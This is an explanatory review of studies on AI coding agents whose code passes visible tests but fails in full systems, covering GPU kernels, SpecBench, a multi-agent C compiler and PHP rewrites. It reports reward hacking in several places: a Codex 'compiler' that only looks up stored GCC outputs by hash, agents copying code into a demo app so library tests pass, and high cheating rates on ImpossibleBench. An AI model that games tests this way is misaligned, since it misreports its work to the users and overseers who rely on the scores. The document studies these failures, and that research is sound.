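The method can fail when a model is repeatable. OpenFold3, the protein program, gave identical results in both runs, but it amplifies any small numerical change. Oliaro and colleagues instead set g by changing a precision setting that they considered harmless, which raised it to 0.157. KDA's discrepancy on this model was 0.112, so it receives the full score. With g at 0.001, KDA would score about 0.78 and fail, and two other agents that passed would also fail.

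### Five agents, on the bench and in the model

Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, and Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, are general coding agents. AKO and KDA direct Claude Opus 5 through several rounds of work, and KDA also has GPT-5.6 Sol review the results. Dr. Kernel is a much smaller model trained to write kernels.

The researchers called a kernel a winner if it passed every public case and was at least as fast as the production version. Each agent produced two sets of winners, one of them written with the lower-level kernels already in place. The researchers installed each complete set in each of the 11 models, for a total of 110 deployments.

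Only 22 of the 110 kernel sets ran correctly. Another 72 crashed, and 15 produced badly wrong output, such as images containing nothing but texture. The remaining set, AKO's for FLUX.1-dev, failed the correctness threshold. After a crash or badly wrong output, the researchers removed the kernel responsible and tried again, until the model worked or they reached a limit on attempts.

The table covers the kernels that the agents wrote independently of one another. The last column gives the average speed of the valid models after these removals.

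| Agent | Level 1 speed | Level 2 speed | Level 3 speed | Models valid unchanged | Models valid after removals | Whole-model speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Kernel | 0.93× | 0.59× | 0.97× | 2 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 0.98× |
| Claude Code | 1.81× | 2.66× | 4.74× | 2 of 11 | 6 of 11 | 1.09× |
| KDA | 1.64× | 2.56× | 3.05× | 4 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 1.13× |
| AKO | 1.84× | 3.35× | 6.48× | 1 of 11 | 7 of 11 | 1.15× |
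| Codex | 1.62× | 2.87× | 2.92× | 1 of 11 | 5 of 11 | 0.96× |

The researchers used the whole-model runs to decide which kernels to remove, so the last two columns are not strictly held-out results. The results for unchanged sets don't have this problem.

Part of the drop in speed is due to Amdahl's law. The largest whole-model gains came on a few models where the new kernels handled most of the computation, up to 2.2 times on the object detector YOLOv10, while speeds for serving most language models stayed within 6% of production. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) estimated a realistic gain of only 1.3% to 2.5% in three tests on language models. The gain is small because most of the time goes to matrix and attention routines that experts have already optimised.

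The kernel-level averages also give every operation equal weight, although a few operations take up most of the running time. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this with a benchmark built from records of Alibaba's inference systems. The benchmark has 30 operations and 440 shapes, weighted by their share of GPU time, and five operations carry about 64% of the weight. The best of six coding agents reached 10.7% of the speed the hardware allows, and none matched the kernels already in use. The chips were different from those in FastKernels, so the results aren't directly comparable.

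Amdahl's law can't explain why some models became slower. Codex's independent kernels reduced the throughput of GLA, a language model, to 0.74 times the original, even though each kernel had been at least as fast as the production version in the public tests. KDA's second set likewise reduced OpenFold3's throughput to 0.62 times the original.

All the agent results come from one type of GPU, Nvidia's B200, and the production software used as the baseline keeps improving. Over four months, new releases of vLLM made the median model 7% faster on this GPU, and one model 2.8 times as fast. A kernel that beats today's version by 10% may have no advantage after the next update.

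### Why the kernels failed

Oliaro and colleagues identified the cause of 245 removals across the two sets. The table counts a kernel once for each model it was removed from, and its last column uses the terms defined earlier.

| What the kernel did | Removals | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed while the model was running | 127 | Distribution shift |
| Broke compilation | 84 | Semantic incompatibility |
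| Gave wrong output | 27 | Could be either |
| Could not be loaded | 4 | Semantic incompatibility |
| Never finished | 3 | Unclear |

The crashes happened on input shapes that the public tests never produced. The researchers had recorded the shapes from real requests, but they tested only 582 of the 87,700 distinct cases, less than 1%. Some operations receive a different shape whenever the number of tokens in a batch changes, so they have thousands of shapes, of which the agents saw five.

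The compilation failures had more to do with how the kernels were written than with their inputs. Many inference systems use torch.compile, a part of PyTorch that traces a model's operations and builds a faster version of it. Some agents wrote kernels that called C++ code directly, which torch.compile could not trace. These kernels still passed the kernel tests because they gave correct answers when run alone, and the tests didn't check whether torch.compile could trace them.

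Some cases belong to both categories. A few kernels for rotary encoding, which represents each word's position in the text for a language model, fixed a batch size that the compiler needed to leave open. This broke a requirement of the surrounding system and also made the kernels too specialised for the inputs they would receive.

The 27 removals for wrong output are more worrying for a user than the crashes, which alert the developer. In these cases the model kept running, and every kernel had passed its own tests.

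### Kernels that fail only together

The table has no row for composition, which the researchers measured separately. The agents' 71 winning layers had passed when they ran on top of production parts. The researchers reran them on the same test cases with the agents' own winning parts underneath, and 26 of the layers (37%) gave wrong results. At level 2, where there are fewer parts to conflict, 29 of 246 winners (12%) failed.

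A layer might fail in this way because it relies on how the production part stores its weights, and the new part stores them differently. Small rounding errors in several parts might also add up. In either case, each part can pass its own test.

Combining the parts can also reduce speed. Claude Code's version of one YOLOv10 section ran 30.3 times as fast as the production version, but only 7.2 times as fast when it used lower-level parts that Claude Code had also written.

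To address this, Oliaro and colleagues had the agents work from the bottom up. They froze each agent's level 1 winners, had it rewrite level 2 on top of them, then froze the level 2 winners and moved on to level 3. Each agent now tested a layer with the parts that layer would actually use. If the layer and a part didn't work together, the agent saw a failing test and could fix the layer.

This produced 80 correct winning layers, compared with the 45 that survived in the earlier experiment. Codex gained the most, going from 5 to 18. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because the 45 layers had passed a test the agents never saw, while the agents wrote the 80 against the same test used to count them. The public score in the first experiment was 71, so the like-for-like improvement is from 71 to 80.

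The complete models provide a better comparison because they were held out both times. Of 55 deployments, the number that worked unchanged rose only from 10 to 12, and the number that worked after removals rose from 38 to 44. The average speedup rose from 1.15 to 1.25 for AKO and from 0.96 to 1.10 for Codex, but KDA's overall score fell slightly.

Working from the bottom up meant that the public tests covered the agent's own parts, but not the compiler or the full range of shapes. Runtime crashes led to about the same number of removals (64 in the first set and 63 in the second), while compilation failures rose from 29 to 55.

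### How KDA overtook Claude Code

Claude Code did better than KDA on the kernel tests. It produced at least as many correct kernels at every level, and its kernels were faster on average. But KDA had a far higher overall FastKernels score, which multiplies three averages from the whole-model tests.

| Average over kinds of model | Claude Code | KDA |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup on valid models | 1.09 | 1.13 |
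| Correctness | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Share of models valid | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Overall score | 0.35 | 1.11 |

Nearly all of the difference comes from reliability. Across the 11 models, 160 of KDA's 171 installations remained after the removals, compared with 85 of Claude Code's 175. Both agents write code with Claude Opus 5, so the underlying model is probably not the reason. KDA's planning and review may have helped, but KDA also used about 40% more working time, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

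KDA still ranks first if the correctness thresholds are halved or doubled. The size of its lead depends more on how the score treats failure. A model that never works is penalised twice, because it lowers both the correctness average and the share of valid models. Without the share of valid models as a factor, Claude Code would score about 0.66 instead of 0.35.

The formula would also give a score of about 1.0 to an agent that installed no kernels, because every model would run as before and all three factors would be about 1. That score would beat eight of the ten entries, all except KDA's two. This helps explain why Dr. Kernel, which had few winning kernels to install, scored 0.63 and finished above Claude Code.

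In practice, a company would keep the original kernels in any model that the new ones broke. If the failed models are counted as running at their original speed, Claude Code's average speedup is about 1.05, compared with KDA's 1.13. KDA's lead is then about 8% instead of a factor of three. The threefold gap is more relevant to someone who wants to install an agent's kernels without testing them first. Oliaro and colleagues acknowledge that the score involves value judgments and publish its components separately.

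### Replacing a kernel in a live engine

For *FlashInfer-Bench*, Xing, Zhai and colleagues (2026) recorded 2,474 test cases for 79 kernel specifications by running language models in SGLang. Their system can replace kernels while SGLang or vLLM is serving requests. When the engine calls an operation, the system looks up the input's shape and runs the fastest kernel that has passed the tests for that shape. If it finds none, as with an unfamiliar shape, it runs the original kernel.

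A winning FastKernels kernel, by contrast, replaces the production module for every shape. Falling back to the original module for untested shapes should prevent many of the crashes, but it can't help when a kernel passes its tests and then gives wrong answers on real values.

According to Xing and colleagues' preprint, the lookup takes one or two microseconds per call, and requests took at most 0.8% longer when the system looked up the original kernel instead of calling it directly.

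To see whether kernel speeds carry over to the whole system, the researchers replaced one operation in SGLang while it served Llama-3.1-8B. The operation adds two arrays and rescales the result. The table gives the times for batches of 64 requests.

| Kernel | Time for the kernel alone | Time for a request |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0112 ms | 934 ms |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0160 ms | 939 ms |
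| Written by GPT-5 | 0.0247 ms | 1,055 ms |

The order is the same in both columns, and Xing and colleagues conclude that faster kernels lead to faster requests. But both generated kernels were slower than the original, so the experiment shows only that slower kernels led to slower requests.

The kernel times also poorly predicted the size of the effect. GPT-5's kernel added 2.8 times as much delay per call as Gemini's, but 24 times as much per request. Each request time is an average of only four requests, so some of this disparity may be noise. The test replaced only one operation, so it could not reveal conflicts between generated kernels.

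## Large programs whose features are tested one at a time

In FastKernels, 37% of the layers that had passed their tests failed once they ran on other parts written by the same agent. The same problem can arise in a large program that an agent writes entirely from scratch, where users rarely need one part alone. *SpecBench* (Zhao et al., May 2026) measures how often this happens. Its visible tests check one feature at a time, and its held-out tests combine features.

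In one run, an SQL database passed all of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones. In another, a C compiler passed 97% of the visible tests and 0% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues count both as reward hacking, although only the compiler had stored the answers to its tests.

### Two test suites for one program

The benchmark has 30 tasks, ranging in size from a JSON parser with a reference implementation of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. For each task, the agent receives a written specification, starter code with empty functions to fill in, and the visible tests, which it can run as often as its budget allows. The gap is the difference between the pass rates on the visible and held-out tests. For the database, it is 65 points.

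Zhao and colleagues say that the held-out tests add no requirements, because the specification and the visible tests already cover every feature and the specification warns that users will combine them. Each task also has a reference implementation that passes both suites. This proves that a program can pass all the tests, but not that someone could write one from the specification, since whoever wrote the reference implementation may have known details that the specification leaves out.

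Other benchmarks do have this problem. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) examined 98 tasks from SWE-Milestone, which takes its tests from existing software projects. In 25 of them, a test relied on a name or file path that the description didn't give and an agent couldn't infer. Groups of tests with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar groups without one. But Ding found almost no such cases in benchmarks whose tasks had been written or screened to match the tests. SpecBench appears to be this kind of benchmark, and its starter code and visible tests show the agent the main names, so the claim is plausible.

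Both suites run the program on its own and differ only in their inputs. In the earlier notation, the gap therefore combines P − I, the loss on fresh inputs of the same kind, and I − S, the loss from distribution shift.

### A database that cannot combine its features

SQL is a language for querying tables of data. SELECT chooses which columns to show, JOIN matches rows from two tables, GROUP BY groups rows that share a value, and HAVING keeps only the groups that meet a condition. The visible tests check each of these separately, and agents often wrote a separate piece of code, or handler, for each.

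Suppose a company has a table of employees (Ana in department 1 with a salary of 40, Ben in department 1 with 50, and Chi in department 2 with 90) and a table of departments (1 is Sales and 2 is Research). This query finds the departments with an average salary above 60:

```
SELECT dept_name, AVG(salary)
FROM employees JOIN departments ON dept_id = id
GROUP BY dept_name
HAVING AVG(salary) > 60
```

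A working database answers it in five steps:

1. JOIN matches each employee with a department, which gives three rows with the columns of both tables.
2. GROUP BY divides the rows into Sales and Research.
3. AVG computes the average salaries, 45 and 90.
4. HAVING drops Sales.
5. SELECT returns one row: Research, 90.

Each step has to pass on its rows and a record of which columns they now contain. A GROUP BY handler doesn't need that record if it only works on a single table. For example, it can group employees by dept_id by looking up the column in the employees table. In the query above, it would look for dept_name in the employees table, find nothing and fail at step 2, even though the JOIN handler had worked correctly.

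Zhao and colleagues describe this failure in the database that scored 100% on the visible tests and 35% on the held-out ones. Its GROUP BY code could not find columns that came from a join, because the handlers had no shared record of columns, table aliases or partly computed averages. The researchers call this pattern feature isolation, and it was the most common type of failure they found. To fix it, the agent would have to redesign the program around a common representation rather than add another handler. The visible tests gave it no reason to do this, because the program already passed them all.

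This task has only 15 visible tests and 11 held-out ones. If each visible test covered a different feature, there would be 105 pairs of features and 455 groups of three, so the held-out tests can sample only a few combinations. Each held-out test counts for about nine percentage points, so a score of 35% is about four passes. By the formula for clean test runs, a database that passed all 11 could still fail up to 24% of similar queries.

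### A compiler that looks up the answers

In the C compiler task, the agent must write a program that translates C code into low-level instructions. Codex found a way to score well without translating anything. It ran the visible test programs through GCC, a standard compiler already installed on the machine, and saved their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" then worked in three steps:

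1. It computed a hash of the source code, a short value that serves as a fingerprint.
2. It looked up the hash in the table.
3. It produced instructions that print the stored output.

A program that isn't in the table has no stored output, and adding even one space to a visible test program would normally change its hash.

The same search had already produced a real compiler.

| Program | Lines of code | Visible tests | Held-out tests | Gap |
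|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real compiler | 7,900 | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Lookup table | 2,900 | 97% | 0% | 97 points |

The search loop, AIDE, selects candidates by their visible scores, so it chose the lookup table. A developer could have built on the real compiler but not on the lookup table.

A third test suite, made of fresh tests of single features, would distinguish the compiler's failure from the database's. It would expose the compiler's lookup table, because the compiler's loss is all P − I. The database would probably pass most of the tests, because its handlers work on single features and its loss comes from the shift to combined queries.

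### Results by program size

Zhao and colleagues spent $38,904 on about 2,000 runs. They used Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source coding agent OpenCode with several other models. Scores on the visible tests were close to 100% in most settings.

The largest gaps were on the largest programs. The worst gap was 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the 90th percentile of the gap, the level that only one run in ten exceeds, and found that it rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference implementation. The paper's abstract gives the increase as 28 points and describes it as an increase in "the gap", but the figure applies to the worst runs, not typical ones. The fit is also loose, with size accounting for about a fifth of the variation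 (R² = 0.21).

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the number of ways features can interact grows much faster than the number of feature tests. In SpecBench, the number of visible tests hardly grows.

| Size of reference | Tasks | Average lines | Average visible tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 10.4 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 4.8 |
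| Over 25,000 | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 1.2 |

The larger programs therefore have much thinner test coverage, and a developer who wrote more tests for a larger program might see a smaller increase in the gap. Programming language and time limits could also contribute to the increase. Seven of the nine smallest programs are in Python, while all the programs in the largest group are in C or Go, and C requires manual memory management. The agents also had the same ten minutes per step for an operating-system kernel as for a JSON parser, although compiler tasks got twenty. The benchmark can't separate these effects from the effect of size itself.

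### Stronger models and longer searches

Stronger models, as measured by the multiple-choice academic exam MMLU, had smaller gaps between their visible and held-out scores. But nearly all the models had about the same visible score, so a smaller gap just means a higher held-out score. The trend shows that stronger models wrote better programs, though it is weak evidence that they were less likely to game the tests.

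No search method was best for every agent. With Codex, AIDE gave the highest held-out score and Autoresearch had the largest gap, while with OpenCode, AIDE had the largest gap. Claude Code used one of the strongest models in the study but still had large gaps, roughly 43 to 48 points, with all three methods. The trend with model strength therefore does not reliably predict the gap for any one agent.

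More search steps did not close the gap either. For Codex and Claude Code, the average gap over the middle half of runs rose late in the search, and the 90th percentile stayed high throughout and often increased. The same group's earlier study of kernels also found that longer searches widened the gap.

A better program can have a larger gap, as with CodeSIM on contest problems. If further work had raised the real C compiler's scores from 53% and 43% to 100% and 70%, its gap would have tripled to 30 points, but it would have been far more useful. Some compilers in the study had a gap of zero because they didn't work at all. A developer choosing between two versions of a program should therefore compare their held-out scores, and use the gap only to judge how much to trust the visible score.

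### Making the combined tests visible

If agents neglect combinations of features because no visible test covers them, adding tests that do should help. Zhao and colleagues tried three versions of the visible suite and kept the held-out suite the same. The first version had only single-feature tests, the second added tests that combine features, and the third added combined tests about as difficult as the held-out ones.

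Adding combined tests reduced the SQL database's gap from 35 points to 9, but the C compiler's gap grew by 25 points, and the gap barely changed on several other tasks. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these tests help when an agent can combine the features but has had no signal to do so, and that they can backfire when the combinations are hard to implement.

The SQL result needs careful interpretation because adding harder tests to the visible suite can shrink the gap without improving the program. Suppose a database passes every single-feature test and 65% of combined ones, a gap of 35 points. If combined tests of the same difficulty make up half of a new visible suite, the same database scores 82.5% on it and the gap falls to 17.5 points. If they make up three-quarters, the gap falls to about 9 points.

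A real improvement is still the more likely explanation, because agents in this study usually brought their visible scores close to 100%. If that happened here too, the held-out score rose from about seven of the 11 tests to ten.

This effect can't explain the C compiler's result, because it makes gaps smaller. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger suite placed conflicting demands on tightly connected code. The result could also be due to chance, since gaps for AIDE runs on this task ranged from 0 to 99 points, with a median of 55. If one more run out of four produced a lookup table, the average gap could rise by almost 25 points.

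Visible tests can also help by protecting features that already work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents a series of requests on the same code. Showing them the tests for earlier requests raised scores by 4 to 5 points for GPT-5.6 and Fable 5. The increase was about the same whether agents or people had written the existing code. Besides catching regressions, the tests revealed names and conventions that later requests relied on.

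An agent could write combined tests itself, since the specification describes the features, but current agents are not very good at this. In *TestSuiteBench* (Vechev, 2026), frontier agents wrote test suites for 165 applications, each with versions containing one planted fault. The suites caught fewer than 60% of the faults and often left out relevant combinations of inputs. Programs that agents wrote from the same specifications passed 82% of the reference tests.

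Agents also seldom go back to check earlier work. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on extending features over two to ten stages. In the stages after a failure, the agents missed the earlier error about 95% of the time. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), one program passed all of its agent-written tests but at first could build little beyond a simple C program. Trying it on real software exposed missing features that took about another week to implement and debug.

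### Gaming the tests or failing at a harder task

Zhao and colleagues base their interpretation of the gap on the argument that a program that met the specification would pass both suites. That is correct, but a program can fall short of the specification without gaming the tests, and ordinary bugs produce a gap when the held-out tests are harder.

If each feature of a database works in 95% of the queries that use it, and faults in different features are independent, the database passes 95% of single-feature tests. A query that combines k features succeeds with probability 0.95^k, which is 86% for three features and 77% for five. A few mistakes by the agent are therefore enough to make its score 9 points lower on three-feature tests than on single-feature tests, and 18 points lower on five-feature tests.

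In the C compiler task, 61 of the 299 held-out tests check whether the compiler rejects invalid programs. These tests don't combine features, but failing them can widen the gap by as much as 20 points. Such failures were the main reason for the gap in Claude's C Compiler, a separate project that a person supervised.

The experiment with combined tests offers some evidence about which explanation is right. The SQL result suggests that agents could build a better database but had no test that required one. On the tasks where the gap barely changed, agents still failed after the researchers had shown them combined tests, which looks more like a lack of ability.

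Zhao and colleagues also inspected a selection of programs and sorted them into genuine solutions, feature isolation, missed edge cases and deliberate exploits. Deliberate exploits were rare. Feature isolation and missed edge cases were much more common, especially among weaker models, and neither requires intent to cheat.

Small positive gaps are common even in honest work. In *BAITBENCH*, most runs did at least slightly worse on the held-out data, and the runs that judges classed as reward hacking had larger gaps. The judges had seen the held-out scores, so the larger gaps don't independently confirm their labels, but the results do suggest that a gap above zero isn't enough evidence of gaming.

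*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) defines reward hacking without reference to intent. It occurs when a benchmark exposes information or control that serves as a shortcut to the score, and people still take the score as evidence of the intended ability. The lookup table clearly meets this definition, since it used the visible test programs in place of a compiler. The SQL database probably doesn't, because its handlers really did what the visible tests checked, even though its score was misleading.

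Another criticism, from *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), is that SpecBench and some other evaluations combine honest failures with deliberate stops in their scores. An agent that delivers a database with a warning that GROUP BY doesn't work after a JOIN gets the same score as one that delivers it without comment. The database with the warning is much safer to use because the user knows what to avoid.

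### Evidence from newer models

Stronger models have since replaced those in SpecBench, but large gaps still occur on related tasks. In *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), coding agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, built other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. For each task, the builders had a written requirement and two visible cases, and six held-out cases covered more of the requirement.

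In 11 of 50 runs, the finished agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases. Those 11 agents averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases, though only one had hard-coded its visible cases. Across all the runs with detailed records, 58% of held-out executions failed basic checks, nearly always because the agent crashed or ran out of time.

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of visible cases on two tasks, with three runs per condition.

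| Task | No cases | Two cases | Four cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF translation | 0.0 | 34.3 | 33.2 |
| Slide generation | 4.2 | 33.5 | 15.2 |

The first two cases helped a lot, probably because they showed the builder what a valid delivery looked like. Adding two more did not help on either task, though three runs are too few to show that they did harm. As in SpecBench, agents did not reliably use the extra examples to write a more general program.

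These gaps aren't directly comparable with SpecBench's, because an AI judge graded the work and the held-out cases tested some requirements that had no visible example. SpecBench has visible tests for the individual features.

Newer models may also cheat more often even as they write better code. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reviewed passing solutions on five benchmarks and found that confirmed cheating generally became more common with successive models, until the release of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. This is compatible with SpecBench's smaller gaps for stronger models, because writing better programs can shrink a model's average gap even if it takes available shortcuts more often.

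The measured rate of cheating also depends heavily on the test. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) reports results for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on two older benchmarks. The four models cheated on 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks in ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the specification and only a shortcut can pass them. They cheated on at most 2% of EvilGenie's contest problems. The low rate of deliberate exploits in SpecBench is therefore weak evidence of what the same agents would do when an honest program can't pass.

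### When the tests miss what the user asked for

SpecBench's formal definition treats the held-out score as the true objective. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge as limitations that the test suite is finite and that a small gap doesn't prove a program correct. A larger suite of the same kind could still miss a requirement that isn't about the program's output.

In *Building to the Test*, for example, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to rebuild an interactive data table as a library that other developers could install in their own applications. The 222 tests of the table's behavior, such as sorting and selecting rows, ran on a demo application because a library does nothing visible until an application uses it.

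In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests, and they delivered real libraries that passed 148 to 189 of them. In the other 12 runs, the agents could run the tests and see which ones failed, but couldn't read the test code. One of these agents never ran the tests, and its library passed 161. The other 11 runs scored 221 or 222.

In seven of those 11, however, the demo contained its own code for at least one of four main functions, and the library's version was missing or unused. One GPT-5.5 run had no library, only a single file of 1,758 lines, and scored 221.

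To confirm this, Ma and colleagues disabled the library's code for resizing columns in two programs that had passed all 29 resizing tests. One program, whose demo used the library, then failed 12 of the tests. The other still passed all 29, because its demo contained a copy of the resizing code and the tests had only run that copy.

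## Code that must behave like an existing compiler or program

Developers often want new code to behave like existing code, such as a compiler that can replace an old one, or a website's files rewritten for a newer version of their programming language. An evaluator can then use the existing program as the reference implementation instead of working out every right answer by hand. But someone still has to choose which of its behaviors to check, and the author of the new code needs some way to learn what those behaviors are.

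### A compiler that accepts invalid programs

Claude's C Compiler is a much bigger project than any single run in SpecBench. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it in two weeks for just under $20,000. The average SpecBench run cost about $19. The compiler can build Linux 6.9 for three types of processor. It passes 99% of most compiler test suites, including the GCC torture suite, a large set of C programs that developers use to check production compilers.

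Zhao and colleagues tested the compiler on SpecBench's C compiler task, where it passed 97.8% of the 46 visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 held-out ones. This gap of 14.5 points is well below the median gap of 55 points for AIDE runs on the same task.

The two accounts of the compiler's development don't agree. Zhao and colleagues describe 186,000 lines of code, developed entirely against the torture suite under continuous human supervision. Carlini describes 100,000 lines, written without active human intervention, and says the agents moved on to real projects such as SQLite after passing 99% of the test suite. The line counts may refer to different versions, since Carlini planned to keep adding changes. As for supervision, Carlini left the programming to the agents but watched for their mistakes and wrote new tests in response.

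About half of SpecBench's held-out tests (150 of 299) come from the torture suite, so they were not really held out from this compiler. If the compiler passed all 150, it passed 99 of the other 149, or 66%. Zhao and colleagues report that it passed over 97% of the tests that combine features in valid programs.

| Held-out tests | Number | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Programs from the torture suite | 150 | 150 (assumed) |
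| Valid programs that combine features | 88 | 86 to 88 |
| Invalid programs that the compiler should reject | 61 | 11 to 13 |

The compiler therefore scored at least 99% on valid programs, slightly better than on the visible tests. The whole gap comes from the invalid programs, and its size depends on how many of them the suite contains. If the suite had twice as many invalid programs and the pass rate for each group stayed the same, the gap would be about 25 points.

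One of the invalid programs passes three numbers to a function that adds two. Another declares the same variable twice. GCC rejects both, but Claude's C Compiler turns them into working programs, so a developer who relies on it to catch such mistakes would get no warning.

The C standard is less strict than these tests. If a program breaks one of the language's syntax rules or constraints, the compiler must issue at least one diagnostic message, but it may then compile the program anyway. Passing too many arguments to a function like this one breaks a constraint, so a compiler that printed a warning and compiled the program would conform to the standard but fail the test. Claude's C Compiler accepted the programs silently, which violates even the standard's weaker rule. Testing for refusal is also reasonable here because Carlini had asked for a compiler compatible with GCC.

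Carlini's tests on real projects could not have revealed the fault, because SQLite and the Linux kernel already compile with GCC and so contain almost nothing a compiler should reject. Compiling the kernel did expose a different kind of fault. To locate bugs, Carlini had GCC compile most of the kernel's files and Claude's C Compiler compile the rest, then narrowed down which files caused a crash. Even after each file worked in this setup, some pairs of files failed when Claude's C Compiler compiled both.

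Zhao and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from the structure of the test suite, not from the model's ability. That is plausible, but nobody gave the agents tests with invalid programs to see whether they could pass them. Carlini writes that the project had nearly reached the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do, and that new features and fixes often broke existing ones. Agents given more tests might have had the same problem.

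### Modernised PHP that no longer runs

A developer who asks a model to update old code can usually compare the result with a working original. In *When Modernization Breaks Working Code*, Mahmud, Khondaker and colleagues (2026) used this comparison to test whether updating the code was better than leaving it alone. They took 100 files from the 2014 version of WordPress, the website software, and asked five models to rewrite each for PHP 8.3, a much newer version of the language WordPress uses, while preserving the code's behavior. Each model saw one file at a time, without the rest of the project, and could not run anything.

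The researchers wrote 630 hidden checks before looking at any of the rewritten files, so they could not write checks around a particular model's mistakes. One researcher chose functions that other code can call, supplied inputs, and worked out the expected outputs and side effects from the original code and WordPress's documentation. A second, who also had not seen the rewritten files, reviewed the checks.

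The original files failed 99 of the checks, because PHP itself had changed. In those cases, the check still required the documented behavior. For example, one function should extract the host name "example.com" from a web address, but under PHP 8.3 the original code returns no host at all. The researchers sorted each result into one of four categories:

- **preserved:** the check passed before and after the rewrite
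- **regression:** it passed before and failed after
- **repair:** it failed before and passed after
- **unrepaired:** it failed both times

They also tested Rector, a conventional tool that updates PHP code by fixed rules. For each category, the table gives the number of checks, the share of originally passing checks that still passed, and the share of originally failing checks that were fixed.

| Version | Preserved | Regressions | Repairs | Unrepaired | Files passing every check |
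|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged files | 531 (100%) | 0 | 0 | 99 | 83 |
| Rector | 519 (98%) | 12 | 62 (63%) | 37 | 82 |
| GPT-5 Codex | 409 (77%) | 122 | 58 (59%) | 41 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 405 (76%) | 126 | 68 (69%) | 31 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 384 (72%) | 147 | 62 (63%) | 37 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 333 (63%) | 198 | 60 (61%) | 39 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 316 (60%) | 215 | 21 (21%) | 78 | 33 |

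Every model left fewer working files than it started with. The originals failed only 99 checks, and all five models caused more than 99 regressions, so even repairing every failed check would not have offset the regressions. Four of the models repaired about as many checks as Rector but caused at least ten times as many regressions.

Most of the damage was avoidable. Rector's rules flagged 511 outdated constructs in the files, but only 37 fail or change behavior under PHP 8.3. Another 85 produce notices, and the other 389 are still valid. Among 73 files that already passed every check and had no construct that needed replacing, the models broke between 26 and 44, while Rector broke six.

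The share of outdated constructs removed, a natural proxy for modernisation, was a poor guide to whether the code still worked. Gemini 2.5 Pro removed 73%, by far the most, but left slightly fewer working files than Claude Sonnet 4, which removed 53%.

The largest group of regressions comes from files that PHP cannot load, which fail all their checks. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 added a return type to `__set`, a special function that PHP calls when a program assigns a value to an inaccessible property. The only return type PHP allows there is `void`, so it rejected the file and all nine checks failed. An agent able to run PHP would have noticed the error immediately.

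Other failures are harder to spot. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote a function so that it throws an exception when it receives an unsupported option. The original returned an error object, which the calling code relies on. A programmer can't see that dependency from the function's file alone.

To estimate how much a simple syntax check would help, Mahmud and colleagues restored the original file whenever PHP's checker rejected the rewrite. The best result rose from 59 working files to 69, compared with 83 for leaving every file unchanged. Current coding agents would probably do considerably better than these models, which were older and had only one attempt at each file. The researchers also chose files with a wide variety of outdated code, so the rates don't apply to PHP projects in general.

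### Programs that compile again but behave differently

A decompiler turns a compiled program back into source code, but that code usually has errors that prevent it from compiling. Huang, Liu and Chi (2026), in *Recompilation Is Not Enough*, used a language model and fixed rules to repair decompiled versions of 104 basic Unix commands. After repair, 91 compiled and passed their tests, nine didn't compile, and four compiled but behaved incorrectly.

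One of the commands was `cut`, which extracts columns from text. Its repaired code compiled and passed a few simple checks, but only two of five tests from the command's official suite. The failures involved its output, its help text and the status code it returns to other programs. After two more rounds of repair using reports of these failures, it passed all five. Because the repair loop used the official tests as feedback, the final 91 measures performance on public tests. A held-out test would need to use the same commands in other ways.

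### When the model writes its own tests

The official tests for `cut` at least came from people who knew what the command should do. If a model writes both a program and its tests, a single misunderstanding can affect both. Liu, Yang and colleagues (*Passing Tests, Missing Semantics*, 2026) looked for such misunderstandings in programs that process DataFrames (tables that code can filter, join and summarise). They took 30 database queries from TPC-DS, a benchmark about a retail business, and described each in words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote a plan, a program and a set of tests from each description.

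The researchers compared three procedures. In the first, the model made one attempt. In the second, it could revise the program up to twice after seeing test failures, but could make only minor changes to the tests. In the third, the model listed the task's requirements, checked whether its plan, program and tests covered them, and could revise all three. The held-out test was a hidden reference, the stored output of the original query. The last column gives the average share of requirements that the researchers judged the code to have fully met.

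| Procedure | Passed its own tests | Matched the reference | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 76.7% |
| Revision after test failures | 29 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 79.1% |
| Revision after checking requirements | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 81.0% |

Revision after test failures added seven passes, but the code met more of the requirements on only one task. On the others, the model made the program and its tests agree without getting the program closer to what the task required.

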